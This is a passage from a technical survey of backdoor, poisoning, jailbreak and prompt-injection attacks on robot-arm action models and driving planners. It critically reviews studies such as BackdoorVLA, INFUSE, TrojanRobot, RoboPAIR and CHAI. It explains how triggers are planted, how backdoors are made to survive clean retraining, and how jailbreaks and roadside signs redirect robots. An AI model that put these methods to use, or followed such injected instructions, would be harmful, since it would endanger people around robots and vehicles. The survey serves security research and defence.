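On OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements, the extra term raised the attack's average success rate across four failures and four LIBERO suites from 43% with ordinary poisoned training to 96%. The extra term made almost no difference on π0.5, because ordinary poisoned training already succeeded in about 94% of triggered runs. Liu and colleagues suggest that π0.5's separate component for generating motion can learn distinct movements for clean and triggered instructions. If so, newer models may be easier to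 backdoor, even with ordinary poisoned training.

The results of ordinary training are erratic, however. For early closing on the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate was 82.4% when 30% of the data was poisoned, 10.2% at 50% and 86.8% at 70%. Adding more poisoned data should not make the rate fall sharply and then recover. Chance differences between training runs may explain part of the swing. The paper lists only one random seed, so some of the gains it attributes to the new method may also depend on the run.

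Changing a word in each phrase, such as "task" to "job", lowered π0.5's average success rate by no more than 1.6 points. This tolerance for rewording makes the attack more robust but also increases the risk of accidental activation.

### A pose and an image together

An attacker can reduce accidental activation by requiring two triggers at once. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* does this in SmolVLA, a model with about 450 million parameters, using the arm's pose and a checkerboard pattern in the camera image.

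The attacker poisons 20% of the recordings. About 58% of the frames in these recordings contain both triggers and the malicious movement. The rest contain only the pose or only half of the image pattern, with the correct movement, to teach the model that part of the combination isn't enough. On a cube-sorting dataset, the backdoor activated in 79% of tests with both triggers and in none with only part of the combination. On a pick-and-place dataset, it activated in 43% of tests with both triggers and 46% with only part of the combination, so the model had not learned to require both.

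The success rates come from tests on 100 recorded frames, in which no robot arm moved. An attack counts as successful if the model's first predicted movement is close enough to the one the attacker wanted. The paper includes a demonstration on a real robot, but the researchers scripted the robot's behaviour instead of running a poisoned model.

Both triggers also require altering the robot's input data. The paper describes the pose as something an attacker could set before the task, but in the poisoned recordings the model receives the same false joint readings at every step, wherever the arm really is. To reproduce that on a working robot, an attacker would have to tamper with its sensor data. The image pattern is a digital change to the whole camera frame, and the paper acknowledges that it is visible. An attacker who can alter both inputs while the robot is running has little need for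 a backdoor.

### A chosen task

BackdoorVLA combines two triggers, an object and a phrase, which in simulation are a popcorn container and the word "magic" between asterisks. Li and colleagues poisoned 4% of the recordings by adding both triggers and replacing the original movements with a sequence taken at random from the same benchmark.

The robot carried out the attacker's sequence in 58.4% of triggered runs on average. The rate was 75.4% for OpenVLA, 51.6% for SpatialVLA and 48.2% for π0-fast, although another part of the paper gives 43% for π0-fast. On LIBERO-10, the average was only 28%. Li and colleagues attribute the low rate to the small number of recordings for each of LIBERO-10's varied tasks. The models' own limits also matter, since SpatialVLA with both triggers planted did about as poorly on its ordinary LIBERO-10 tasks (19% completed) as on the attacker's (21%).

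In a test on a real Franka arm running π0-fast, the user asked the robot to put a blue cup on a plate. When the trigger, a blue cube plus the same phrase, was present, the robot instead put a piece of toy fried chicken on the plate or in a rubbish can, depending on which of two backdoored models it was running. It did so in 50% of triggered trials and completed 60% of its ordinary tasks. TabVLA, an attack that forces the gripper open, had a success rate of over 90% in simulation but 20% on the same arm.

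Huang and colleagues make the robot perform a task chosen by the attacker, using much less poisoned data. For OpenVLA-OFT on the Spatial suite, they replaced five of 500 recordings. The trigger is an object such as a cup, and the attack aims to make the robot pick it up and place it on a plate without any change to the user's instruction. This makes the attack easier to carry out than BackdoorVLA, because nobody has to say a trigger phrase.

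First, with the model frozen, a program adjusts the object's surface pattern, size and position in rendered images so that the model attends more to the object, attends less to the words that name the user's target, and predicts movements closer to those the attacker wants. The program can do this gradually because the renderer lets it calculate how each small change to the object affects the model's output.

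Huang and colleagues then train two adapters, one on clean recordings and one on poisoned recordings. In ordinary training, both kinds of examples update the same weights, so hundreds of clean examples counteract what the model learns from the few poisoned ones. Training the adapters separately prevents the clean examples from directly overwriting the second adapter. A further step corrects updates to that adapter if they would harm performance on ordinary tasks. Finally, they merge both adapters into the model's weights, so that no separate file can be removed.

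The table gives averages over the four LIBERO suites, with 500 clean and 500 triggered runs in each. All three attacks used 1% poisoned data.

| Model | Clean success, without / with the new backdoor | Attacker's task: GoBA | Attacker's task: BackdoorVLA | Attacker's task: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% / 72.2% | 7.7% | 10.6% | 75.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% / 93.2% | 17.2% | 16.8% | 79.0% |
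| π0 | 94.2% / 91.1% | 13.3% | 17.9% | 78.3% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% / 93.2% | 13.9% | 16.6% | 80.3% |

The older attacks failed late in the task. On the Spatial suite, the robot nearly always approached the trigger object but often didn't complete the remaining steps after lifting it. With GoBA on OpenVLA-OFT, the share of successful runs fell by almost 50 percentage points between lifting and releasing. A few poisoned recordings are apparently enough to make a robot reach for the wrong object, but not to make it finish the wrong task reliably.

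The comparison may exaggerate the improvement. Huang and colleagues trained the older attacks on OpenVLA-OFT from its base weights, but started their own method from a model already trained on the ordinary tasks. Li and colleagues reported 61% for BackdoorVLA on OpenVLA with 2% poisoned data, so 10.6% with 1% is a steep drop, although the two studies used different target tasks. The success rates without a backdoor come from other published evaluations, which may have used different procedures.

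A poisoning rate as low as 1% matters most to an outsider who slips recordings into another developer's dataset, but the outsider can't make the developer train two adapters and merge them. Someone who controls the training can poison as much data as they like, provided the robot still does its job. The redesigned object would help the outsider more, because anyone can optimise it in advance on a public model. On OpenVLA-OFT and the Spatial suite, it raised attack success from 20.4% to 86.4% with the full training method. With a single shared adapter, attack success with the redesigned object was still 68.8%, and clean success fell from 95.2% to 89.2%.

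Huang and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a real arm, with 200 clean and two poisoned recordings for each of four tasks. When an extra blue cup was on the table, the robot put it on a white plate in 46 of 80 trials and failed the user's task in 72 of 80. Without the cup, it completed the user's task in 48 of 80 trials, compared with 50 of 80 for a model without the backdoor. This is good evidence that two poisoned recordings per task can redirect a real robot, though not reliably. The experiment doesn't show how the robot would treat a different cup, because the clean trials had no extra object on the table.

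### Words or objects?

*FlowHijack* recommends visual triggers partly because models such as π0 attend mainly to visual input. It bases this on two tests of a clean model. Adding "with cup" to an instruction to open a drawer didn't change what the robot did, and the robot still put a bowl on a plate when the instruction left out the word "bowl". These tests show that a clean model ignores some changes in wording, which helps an attacker, but they don't show whether a model can be trained to react to a phrase.

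The studies that trained such backdoors got different results. The last row of the table shows the average of Liu and colleagues' results for ordinary poisoned training.

| Test | Words only | Image only | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorVLA, chosen task, three models | 66.7% | 46.2% | 58.4% |
| TabVLA, forced gripper opening, three models | 94.9% | 88.3% | 93.5% |
| The four TrapVLA failures, OpenVLA-OFT | 43.2% | 52.7% | Not tested |

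BackdoorVLA's trigger phrase worked more often than its trigger object, which appears in the image, in all 12 combinations of model and suite. The gap was widest on the Goal suite, where the scene stays much the same and the instruction specifies the task. OpenVLA completed the attacker's task there in 100% of runs with the phrase and 5.3% with the object. A model that has learned to choose its task from the words can probably learn a malicious task in the same way.

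Adding the object to the phrase lowered the average success rate. Each poisoned recording contained both triggers, so the model could learn from either one, and Li and colleagues think the two interfered with each other. They don't report testing a model trained on both triggers with only one present, so BackdoorVLA may not need both.

The TrapVLA results slightly favour image triggers under ordinary training, but an extra training term raised the result for text triggers to 96%. Liu and colleagues didn't try that term with image triggers. Since π0.5 learned the trigger phrases well even without the extra term, weak attention to language is a poor reason to rule out text triggers on this family of models. *FlowHijack*'s other objection to text triggers, that an attacker can't easily change what a user says, still stands.

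### From robot arms to cars

All of these attacks target robot arms, but driving models such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 also output a trajectory directly. The most sophisticated attack is not always the most dangerous. An attacker who can cause only an uncontrolled failure can usually make a tabletop arm do little more than drop a cup, but the same kind of failure in a car at speed could kill someone.

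The robot-arm results don't show how often a backdoor would succeed in such a car. A failed grasp ends a LIBERO task, but a car can recover from one bad trajectory if the next is sound, and a separate safety layer may reject the bad one before the car follows it. An inspector can also compare Alpamayo-R1's written explanation with the car's motion. But a backdoor confined to the part of the model that generates the trajectory could leave the explanation correct while the car did something else.

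## Backdoors inherited from shared checkpoints and third-party modules

A developer inherits a backdoor by adopting a component that someone else has compromised, even if the developer's own data is clean. Few companies or laboratories can afford to train a large model from scratch, so driving and robot projects usually start from a checkpoint (a downloadable file of trained weights) or buy finished modules.

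### Four kinds of inheritance

What a new owner can inspect, and what might remove the backdoor, depends on the component.

| Inherited component | What the new owner can inspect | What could erase the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Finished checkpoint, used unchanged | Its weights and its behaviour in tests, but rarely all of its training data | Nothing, unless the owner retrains or replaces it |
| Backbone, the pretrained model on which the owner builds a driving or robot model | The same, plus the data for the owner's own training | The owner's training, though usually only as a side effect |
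| Adapter | Its weights, and the model's behaviour with and without it | Unloading it, if it is still a separate file |
| Third-party perception or planning module | What goes in and what comes out; its code or weights only if the supplier provides them | Replacing it, or retraining it if the owner has the weights |

An adapter is the easiest of these to remove, but the owner loses the skill it was meant to add. A supplier can prevent its removal by merging the adapter into the model before publishing it, as Huang and colleagues do in their attack on robot arms.

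A backbone is the hardest case to judge, because the owner's training changes the model but may not change it enough to remove a backdoor. Training a new adapter leaves the inherited weights unchanged. If a weight matrix $W_b$ contains part of a backdoor, the layer uses $W_b + BA$ after training, and the backdoor disappears only if the adapter's term $BA$ happens to counteract it.

### A compromised module in a sound robot

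*Robot Collapse* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes TrojanRobot, an attack that adds one module to a common three-part system for controlling a robot arm. GPT-4-turbo, the planner, breaks the user's request into steps and names the objects involved. A vision model finds those objects in the camera image, and control software moves the arm. The added module is a vision-language model, which the attacker inserts between the planner and the vision model.

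Suppose a user asks the robot to put a pen on a book. A text model extracts the list "pen, book" and passes it to the inserted module along with the camera image. If the trigger object is not in view, the module returns the list unchanged. If it is, the module returns "book, pen", a text model writes the new order back into the planner's output, and the arm tries to put the book on the pen. For a list of $k$ objects, the rule is

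$$[O_1,\dots,O_k] \;\mapsto\; \begin{cases}[O_1,\dots,O_k], & \text{no trigger}\\ [O_k,O_1,\dots,O_{k-1}], & \text{trigger in view}\end{cases}$$

The original planner and vision model work correctly throughout.

In the basic scheme, the inserted module is moondream2, a small open model. The researchers fine-tuned it on 270 examples made from phone photographs, half of which showed the trigger, a yellow CD. The stronger scheme states the rule in the system prompt of a large model such as GPT-4o. This changes no weights, so it resembles the openly stated rule of Obidov and colleagues more than a poisoned checkpoint.

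The large model can also replace every object in the list with the same one, so that the arm leaves everything where it is, or substitute an object of the attacker's choice. An attack counts as successful when the robot carries out the attacker's version of the task. The simulator figures are averages over four systems whose planners write programs, and those for the real arm, a UR3e, are averages over four vision models on 18 everyday tasks.

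| Version | Simulators, clean performance | Simulators, attack success | Real arm, clean performance | Real arm, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 82% | – | 59% | – |
| Basic, changed order | 82% | 58% | 53% | 17% |
| Stronger, changed order | 86% | 86% | 50% | 35% |
| Stronger, objects stay in place | 83% | 86% | 59% | 56% |
| Stronger, attacker's object | 85% | 90% | 59% | 44% |

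Poor recognition of the trigger probably explains most of the basic scheme's weakness on the real arm. In a separate test on pictures from that arm's camera, moondream2 returned the intended altered list in only 32% of triggered cases. The arm completed 59% of its ordinary tasks, and multiplying the two rates gives 19%, close to the measured 17%. At camera angles above 60 degrees, moondream2 never returned the altered list.

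The stronger scheme also depends on the uncompromised vision model. When the attacker substituted an object, the success rate ranged from 0% with one vision model to 83% with another, perhaps because some models could not reliably find the substitute. The 56% success rate for keeping objects in place should be compared with a baseline, because the arm failed 41% of ordinary tasks without any attack, and some of those failures may also have left the objects in place.

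GPT-4o sometimes mistook other blue objects, including a bin and an umbrella, for the trigger, which was a blue block. The clean tests don't measure how often this would happen in a room full of similar objects. Changing the order of the objects has no effect when a request names only one.

Wang, Pan and colleagues compare their scheme with the contextual backdoor attack of Liu and colleagues, which averaged 85% in three of the four simulators. The results for those three simulators match the ones Liu and colleagues published, apart from rounding, so this seems to be a comparison with published results, not a new test. In the same simulators, the stronger versions of TrojanRobot averaged about 84%, 85% and 88%. This is not a clear advantage, especially since the two attacks make the robot do different things.

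A more important difference is that the contextual attack needs poisoned demonstrations and a malicious function, while TrojanRobot needs access to the chain of modules. Wang, Pan and colleagues assume that the victim hires an untrusted company to connect the modules. Such a company could also change the list of object names with an object detector and a few lines of ordinary code, so the vision-language model makes the attack more flexible but doesn't provide the access. If the system keeps logs, the owner can check whether the object names that leave the planner are the same ones that reach the vision model, as they should be.

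### What clean training does to a backdoor

Clean training can only weaken a backdoor indirectly, because its examples don't contain the trigger. Let $q$ be a clean example, $L(q)$ the model's error on it and $\eta$ the size of one training step. For a small step, the log probability of the attacker's decision $a^*$ in a triggered situation $q'+t$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta \log P(a^* \mid q'+t) \approx -\eta\; \nabla_\theta \log P(a^* \mid q'+t)\cdot \nabla_\theta L(q)$$

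Each gradient measures how strongly each weight affects the quantity being differentiated. The product can be large if the planted rule and the clean task depend on the same weights, in which case training on the task may damage the rule. If they depend on different weights, the product is close to zero and the rule remains. An owner who knows the trigger can instead train on examples that pair it with correct answers, which directly reduces the probability of $a^*$.

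Jiao and colleagues tested two ways to remove a word-triggered backdoor from a planner in the two-lane HighwayEnv task. Further training on a small clean dataset lowered attack success from 100% to 58%. Training on inputs that contained the trigger phrase, paired with correct reasoning and decisions, lowered it to 0%. The planner's clean accuracy was 100% before and after each kind of training, so a test on ordinary scenes could not have shown whether the backdoor was still there.

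It is unclear what the remaining 58% means, because a planner that chose between the two lanes at random would be wrong half the time. Clean training may have destroyed the planted rule in some trials, so that the phrase only made the planner's choice of lane unreliable. That would still be dangerous in a car, but the attacker would no longer control the choice.

Jiao and colleagues also added random words and rewrote sentences while the model was learning the backdoor, and attack success stayed at 100%. This simulates a developer who varies the wording of a dataset without knowing it is poisoned. It doesn't show whether the same measure would help someone who had already downloaded a poisoned model.

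A developer may train against a trigger by accident, by adding examples of braking for grey bins to fix what looks like an ordinary gap in the data. Jiao and colleagues tested this kind of training only on the trigger phrase, so it is uncertain how well it would work when the trigger is a scene.

### Conflicting tests on robot arms

The action-model papers disagree about how well BadVLA, an attack that makes a robot arm fail whenever a trigger appears, survives further training. In *BadVLA* (2025), the researchers planted the backdoor using one suite of LIBERO tasks, then trained the model on clean recordings from one of the other three. Across all 12 combinations, attack success on the new tasks was between 71% and 100%.

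These rates come from a formula that also takes clean performance into account:

$$\text{ASR} = \min\left(1,\;\left(1-\frac{s_t}{c_t}\right)\frac{s}{c}\right)$$

Here $s$ and $s_t$ are the backdoored model's task success rates without and with the trigger, and $c$ and $c_t$ are the same rates for a clean model. In every combination, the reported result matches what the formula gives if the robot failed in all triggered runs. The lowest rate, 71%, reflects worse ordinary performance (70% of tasks completed, compared with 98% for a clean model), not a weaker backdoor. This suggests that clean training hardly affected the backdoor.

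Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, found the opposite when they planted BadVLA in base models and then trained those models on clean data, as a customer would. The attack's average success rate after this training, calculated with the same formula, was only 31.7% on OpenVLA and 45.2% on π0.5.

The results may differ because the tests retrained different weights. BadVLA's second stage freezes the part of the model that processes images. If the later clean training froze it too, that training could not have erased a backdoor stored there. But Zhou and colleagues' result is harder to explain given their own measurements. They found that a customer's training changed the image and language parts 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that handle movement, so a backdoor in the image part should have had a good chance of surviving. Settling the disagreement will probably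 require running both tests with the same weights free to change.

Zhou and colleagues designed an attack, INFUSE, to exploit these stable parts. They first train a clean model on several sets of tasks and measure how much each part changes. The simplest of their three measures is the average change in a part's $N_i$ weights:

$$D_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{p=1}^{N_i}\left|\theta_{i,p}^{\text{after}}-\theta_{i,p}^{\text{before}}\right|$$

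The second measure gives more weight to changes that strongly affect the model's error, and the third compares the part's internal activity before and after training. They combine the three into one score, choose the parts with the lowest scores, and train only those on a mixture of clean recordings and poisoned ones, in which an object such as a blue mug is the trigger. The table shows the results after the customer's clean training.

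| Model and test | Clean success, without / with INFUSE | Attack success, INFUSE | Attack success, BadVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 96.4% / 95.0% | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 96.8% / 90.7% | 85.9% | 45.2% |
| SpatialVLA, SimplerEnv | 42.7% / 40.8% | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, real Franka arm | 29.3% / 28.3% | 79.8% | 36.6% |

Attack success after clean training depended mostly on which weights carried the backdoor. It was 42.2% when Zhou and colleagues planted the backdoor in all parts of OpenVLA, but 10.8% when they used only the parts that change most. Later training may thus remove much of a backdoor's effect, but perhaps very little if the attacker planned for it.

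The real-arm result looks stronger than it is, because the formula measures failures relative to a clean model. The clean model completed only about 29% of its tasks, and the backdoored model completed about 5% with the mug in view, so the backdoor accounts for roughly 24 additional failures in every 100 runs. The poisoned recordings teach the model specific actions chosen by the attacker, but the formula counts any failure of the user's task, so the results don't show how often the robot carried out those actions.

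Another weakness is that Zhou and colleagues chose the stable parts by measuring changes on the same LIBERO suites they later used for the customer's training, although the attacker in their scenario has no access to the customer's data. This probably helped the attack only a little, since the choice was between large components such as the image encoder and the movement output. The SpatialVLA test also eases this concern, because the customer's training there used a different dataset from the attacker's.

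*ATAAT* (2026) explains why backdoors survive later clean training in a similar way to Zhou and colleagues. It argues that an attacker can store the backdoor's rule in weights that were dormant during earlier tasks, and that clean training mainly changes the active weights. This is plausible, but a new task might use some of the dormant weights, and training could then change them too.

### Longer chains of training

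Chatbots and software agents often go through several rounds of training after the backbone is finished. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the data used to pretrain a language model, then trained the model on clean data in three rounds to make it an agent that runs commands on a computer. When the trigger was an ordinary string of text, the attack success rate for a 4-billion-parameter model was 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% after the three rounds. When the trigger was a rare string, the rate stayed between 10% and 14%.

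In the high figures, a prompt counts as a success if the agent produces the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, a 92% success rate would mean $1-(1-p)^{32}=0.92$, so $p$ would be about 8%. Such an attack would usually fail on a single decision, but a vehicle that kept the trigger in view for 32 decisions would give it many chances to succeed.

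Later training doesn't always weaken a backdoor further. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) found that supervised training on clean examples reduced attack success without eliminating it, and that reinforcement learning afterwards sometimes raised it again. The attack success rate rose from 6% to 12% in one 30-billion-parameter model, and from 34% to 42% in a 7-billion-parameter model with a backdoor designed to last. These increases are small and may be due to chance, but they provide no evidence that reinforcement learning removes what remains of the backdoor.

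*MetaBackdoor* (2026) tested whether a backdoor still works after fine-tuning on an unrelated task. Input length triggers the backdoor, which makes a language model reveal its system prompt. After fine-tuning on news classification, the attack still succeeded about 40% of the time. The model classified 91.55% of items correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model trained from a clean base.

An owner can also discard the inherited weights and train a new model to imitate the old one's answers on clean inputs. Developers do this, for instance, to get a model small enough for a vehicle's computer. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026), imitation almost completely removed backdoors with ordinary artificial triggers from image classifiers, because the new model never saw the old one respond to those triggers. It did not remove a backdoor built on features that also occur in clean pictures.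 Imitation might therefore remove a planner's backdoor more reliably if the trigger is a rare phrase than if it is a scene that shares most of its features with ordinary traffic, but this is untested.

The closest known work on driving is *BadDreamer* (2026), an attack on a world model, which predicts how the scene ahead will develop. The attacker adds poisoned videos to the data a developer uses to fine-tune this model. When the trigger is present, the world model predicts a clear road, and a separate action module that relies on the prediction plans a path without evasive action. The attacker doesn't alter the action module or its training labels. The attack shows how a poisoned upstream model can affect a car's planned path, but the poison enters during the developer's own fine-tuning rather than before it.

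No known study tests the full chain, in which a new owner takes a poisoned backbone, trains it on clean driving data and uses it to control a vehicle. The robot-arm experiments make it likely that some backdoors would survive this training, since driving models have similar components. But the experiments provide little evidence of the success rate in a car, where the training data, decision speed and safety checks are different.

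### Where the checkpoints come from

Research on robot arms relies on a small group of open models. Li and colleagues describe OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-fast as commonly used, and Zhou and colleagues count OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0.5 among the mainstream models in 2026. This evidence covers use in research and doesn't show how many commercial robots run on these checkpoints.

Shared checkpoints are themselves built on earlier models. OpenVLA is a fine-tuned version of Prismatic, a vision-language model whose language component is Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. OpenVLA's developers trained it on 970,000 robot demonstrations. A laboratory that fine-tunes OpenVLA for its own arm relies on the work of at least three earlier groups and on everyone who supplied demonstrations. If 0.1% of the demonstrations were poisoned, the training set would contain 970 poisoned demonstrations.

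Driving models also use general-purpose parts. The two question-answering models that Wang and colleagues attacked with graffiti combine CLIP, a pretrained image encoder, with versions of T5, a pretrained language model. A backdoor in CLIP could in principle reach both robots and cars, but it would work only if the parts added later responded to it in a harmful way.

Publishers usually document a checkpoint's origin in a model card, which names the base model, the training data and the licence. A hub that hosts the file generally cannot verify how the training was done. A digital signature can prove who published a file, and a checksum can prove that nobody has changed it since, but neither can reveal a poisoned example in the training data. Repeating the training would be a stronger check, but it is expensive, and two runs rarely produce identical weights even when nobody has tampered with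 either.

### Malicious files and malicious weights

Malicious code in a downloaded model's file and a backdoor in its weights are unrelated threats. Some older file formats, such as Python's pickle, can contain code that runs as soon as someone loads the file. That code might steal passwords or install other software, regardless of what the model does. A learned backdoor consists only of ordinary weights and has no effect until the model runs and the trigger appears.

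In 2024 the security company JFrog found harmful code in the files of about 100 models on Hugging Face, a large public hub. Loading one of these models opened a connection through which an outsider could control the computer. Scanners can look for such code, and newer formats such as safetensors avoid the problem by storing only numbers and their labels.

The safetensors format does not protect against a learned backdoor, because it stores poisoned weights unchanged. Mithril Security demonstrated a related risk in 2023, when it edited an open language model to answer a particular question falsely and uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name close to the original developer's. The edit was in the weights, so a scan for malicious code would have found nothing. This was a research demonstration, and the model was unrelated to driving or robots.

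These cases show that people can upload harmful files and altered models to a public hub, but not that anyone has published a backdoored planner there. Jiao and colleagues assume such a release in their scenario, but they kept their own backdoored models offline.

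## How backdoors differ from jailbreaks, prompt injection and adversarial examples

A backdoor depends on a rule that someone planted in the language-model planner earlier, while jailbreaks, prompt injections and adversarial examples can make the planner misbehave without one. A jailbreak is a request worded so that an intact model drops its safety restrictions. In a prompt injection, the model reads text that it should treat only as data, such as a notice on a wall, and follows it as an instruction. An adversarial example is an input, often a patterned patch or an odd-looking object, that an attacker designs to exploit an error the model already makes.

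In the notation used for the attacker's aims, $M_0$ is the intact planner, $M_b$ the backdoored one, $q$ an ordinary situation and $a^*$ the decision the attacker wants. Against an intact planner, the attacker can choose only an addition $x$ to the input. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses both the altered planner and the trigger $t$:

$$\text{intact: } \max_{x}\ \Pr[M_0(q+x)=a^*] \qquad\qquad \text{backdoor: } \max_{M_b,\,t}\ \Pr[M_b(q+t)=a^*]$$

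The backdoor attacker also wants $M_0$ to ignore the trigger, whereas the other attackers need their input to work on $M_0$.

### Four tests

Four questions separate most cases:

- Alteration: did someone change part of the system beforehand?
- Comparison: does a system without that change respond to the same input in the same way?
- Persistence: does the effect return for other users and in new sessions, without the attacker taking part?
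- Dormancy: does the system behave normally when the trigger is absent?

For a backdoor, the answers are yes, no, yes and yes. The persistence test concerns the system, not its surroundings. A misleading sign on a lamp post may affect every passing car for a month, but it leaves no lasting change in any of them. The dormancy test separates backdoors from plain sabotage but not from jailbreaks, since an intact robot also behaves normally until someone jailbreaks it.

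None of the tests establishes intent, so an accidental gap in the training data could still look the same as a planted rule.

### Measuring the comparison

The word-trigger experiments of Jiao and colleagues provide the numbers for the comparison test, because their benign distinguishability rate measures how much the trigger phrase changes a clean planner's accuracy. In the two-lane HighwayEnv task, every error is the wrong lane choice the attacker wants, so the error rate is also the rate of the attacker's outcome. The honestly trained GPT-3.5 got every choice right without the phrase, and its reported change is −1.6 points. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, the minus sign must mean that the phrase lowered it to 98.4%.

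The table gives the share of wrong lane choices under all four conditions.

| Model | Honest training, no phrase | Honest training, phrase | Backdoor, no phrase | Backdoor, phrase | Effect of the planted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 100% | 97.6 points |
| LLaMA-2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% | 100.0 points |
| PaLM 2 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 100% | 96.0 points |

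The last column subtracts the phrase's effect on the clean planner from its effect on the backdoored one:

$$B = \big[p_b(t)-p_b(0)\big]-\big[p_0(t)-p_0(0)\big]$$

Here $p$ is how often the attacker's outcome occurs, the subscripts stand for the backdoored and clean planners, and $t$ and $0$ mean with and without the trigger. If $B$ is close to zero, the input works about equally well on both planners, so the planted rule does not explain its effect.

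A fair comparison requires a clean planner fine-tuned on the same benign data as the backdoored one. GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning chose the wrong lane 36% of the time with the phrase in its input and 31% of the time without it, so the phrase explains few of its errors.

The same calculation doesn't work for the nuScenes scenes, because accuracy there measures agreement with GPT-4's reference decisions, while attack success counts dangerous manoeuvres. The honestly trained GPT-3.5 disagreed with the reference in 30% of cases when the phrase was present, but some of those disagreements may have been harmless, such as slowing down instead of holding speed.

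### Jailbreaks: persuading an intact robot

The best-known robot jailbreak is RoboPAIR, which *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) adapted from a chatbot attack called PAIR. An attacking language model writes a request, the robot's model answers, and a judge scores how harmful the answer is. The attacking model then uses the score to improve the request, for up to ten rounds. PAIR often elicited essays or invented commands instead of actions, so RoboPAIR gives the attacking model and the judge information about the robot, and adds another model that checks whether the answer uses commands the robot really has.

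The tests covered three systems: Dolphins, a driving model from NVIDIA that answers questions about video; the Jackal, a wheeled robot with a GPT-4o planner; and the Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog that takes voice commands and appears to use GPT-3.5. Each was tested on seven harmful tasks, such as hitting a pedestrian or blocking an emergency exit, with five trials per task.

| System | Direct request | Repeated request with fewer details | PAIR | RoboPAIR |
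|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 9 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Jackal | 1 of 35 | 32 of 35 | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Go2 | 3 of 35 | 34 of 35 | 17 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

The definition of success differs between rows. An attack on Dolphins succeeded if the model wrote a dangerous plan, which no car carried out, whereas an attack on the robot dog succeeded only if the robot performed the action. All five successful direct requests to Dolphins asked it to ignore a stop sign.

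Repeating a request with fewer details worked almost as well as the RoboPAIR jailbreak, so the robots may have had few restrictions to remove. Walking forward is harmless unless someone is in the way, so a model that receives only the command "walk forward" has no reason to refuse. Robey and colleagues conclude that such robots are unsafe even without a clever attacker, because whether a command is harmful depends on the situation.

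A jailbreak requires no earlier alteration and works on any copy of the same robot, but its effects can outlast the request. Robey and colleagues got the Go2 to switch off its obstacle avoidance, which would endanger the next user if it stayed off. The persistence test should therefore check for the rule that produces the attacker's decision rather than for lasting damage.

In *BadRobot*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who can only speak to the robot. They wrote 277 harmful requests for physical actions and compared plain requests with three kinds of jailbreak, using GPT-4-turbo as the main planner. Plain requests produced a harmful action 25% of the time. The rate rose to 83% when the attacker told the robot to play a villain, 66% when the attacker exploited the model's tendency to refuse in its spoken answer but still output the command, and 65% when the attacker rephrased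 the harmful act to sound innocent. On a real robot arm, with 35 trials per attack, the rate of harmful actions averaged 69% with the jailbreaks and 23% without.

Existing chatbot jailbreaks succeeded less often than plain requests, with average success rates between 1% and 14%. Zhang and colleagues explain that these prompts conflict with the robot's standing instructions, so the model may accept the harmful request but fail to act as a robot.

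The results for GPT-3.5, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o don't show how often a robot running a 2026 model would comply. The 2026 survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* gives a weaker reason for caution, that methods like RoboPAIR need a lot of computation and significant access to the target. But ten rounds is not many, and the *BadRobot* attacker only has to speak to the robot.

### Signs that instruct a vehicle

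*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of prompt injection. In direct injection, the attacker tampers with the task before it reaches the robot, for instance in a job queue. In indirect injection, the attacker leaves the task intact and puts text where the robot will see it, such as on a label or a printed notice. The robot system in that study can't read text from images, so the experiments add the words directly to the robot's list of observations. They therefore test whether the model follows the injected text, but not whether the robot can read it through a camera.

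*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test with real signs. The attacker can query the target model but can't change it. A language model proposes short phrases, the researchers add each phrase to images as a sign, and a search program adjusts the wording and colours until the sign works across many images. The targets were the published versions of GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

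On driving images that the search had not used, GPT-4o chose the attacker's manoeuvre in 2% of cases without a sign and 82% with one. InternVL's rate rose only from 33% to 51%, so almost two thirds of its apparent successes would probably have happened anyway. In a flight simulator, a drone choosing between a clear roof and one covered in debris always landed on the clear one. When the researchers put a sign on the debris-covered roof, the drone chose that roof in 92% of runs.

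Burbano and colleagues also printed signs to attack a small robotic vehicle that had another vehicle parked in its path. An attack succeeded if the model told the robotic vehicle to go forward.

| Model | No sign | Sign on the parked vehicle | Sign beside the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

These rates come from photographs taken in the test area, so they describe the model's commands, not collisions. The no-sign condition removed both the sign and the object that held it. A blank sign would have been a better control, but a blank sheet of paper is unlikely to account for a rise of more than 80 points in GPT-4o's rate.

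An unaltered planner usually followed the sign, but the trigger phrase had almost no effect on it. Nobody had altered GPT-4o, so whatever made it follow the sign was already part of the model.

In one case, GPT-4o wrote that driving forward could cause a collision, then treated the sign as evidence that forward was safe. It may have used the sign as information rather than as an instruction. The drone's sign was also a false claim about the roof, not a command. Such signs are harder to classify as prompt injection, and a convincing forgery of an official road sign is harder still, because a careful human driver would follow it too.

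### Where signs meet adversarial examples

Adversarial examples usually exploit a model's perception rather than its processing of text. Burbano and colleagues cite dirt patterns on a road that mislead lane-keeping software and 3D-printed objects that confuse a car's perception. Such attacks often need a precise pattern, which distance, lighting and camera noise can spoil. A written command survives these changes better because it only has to be legible.

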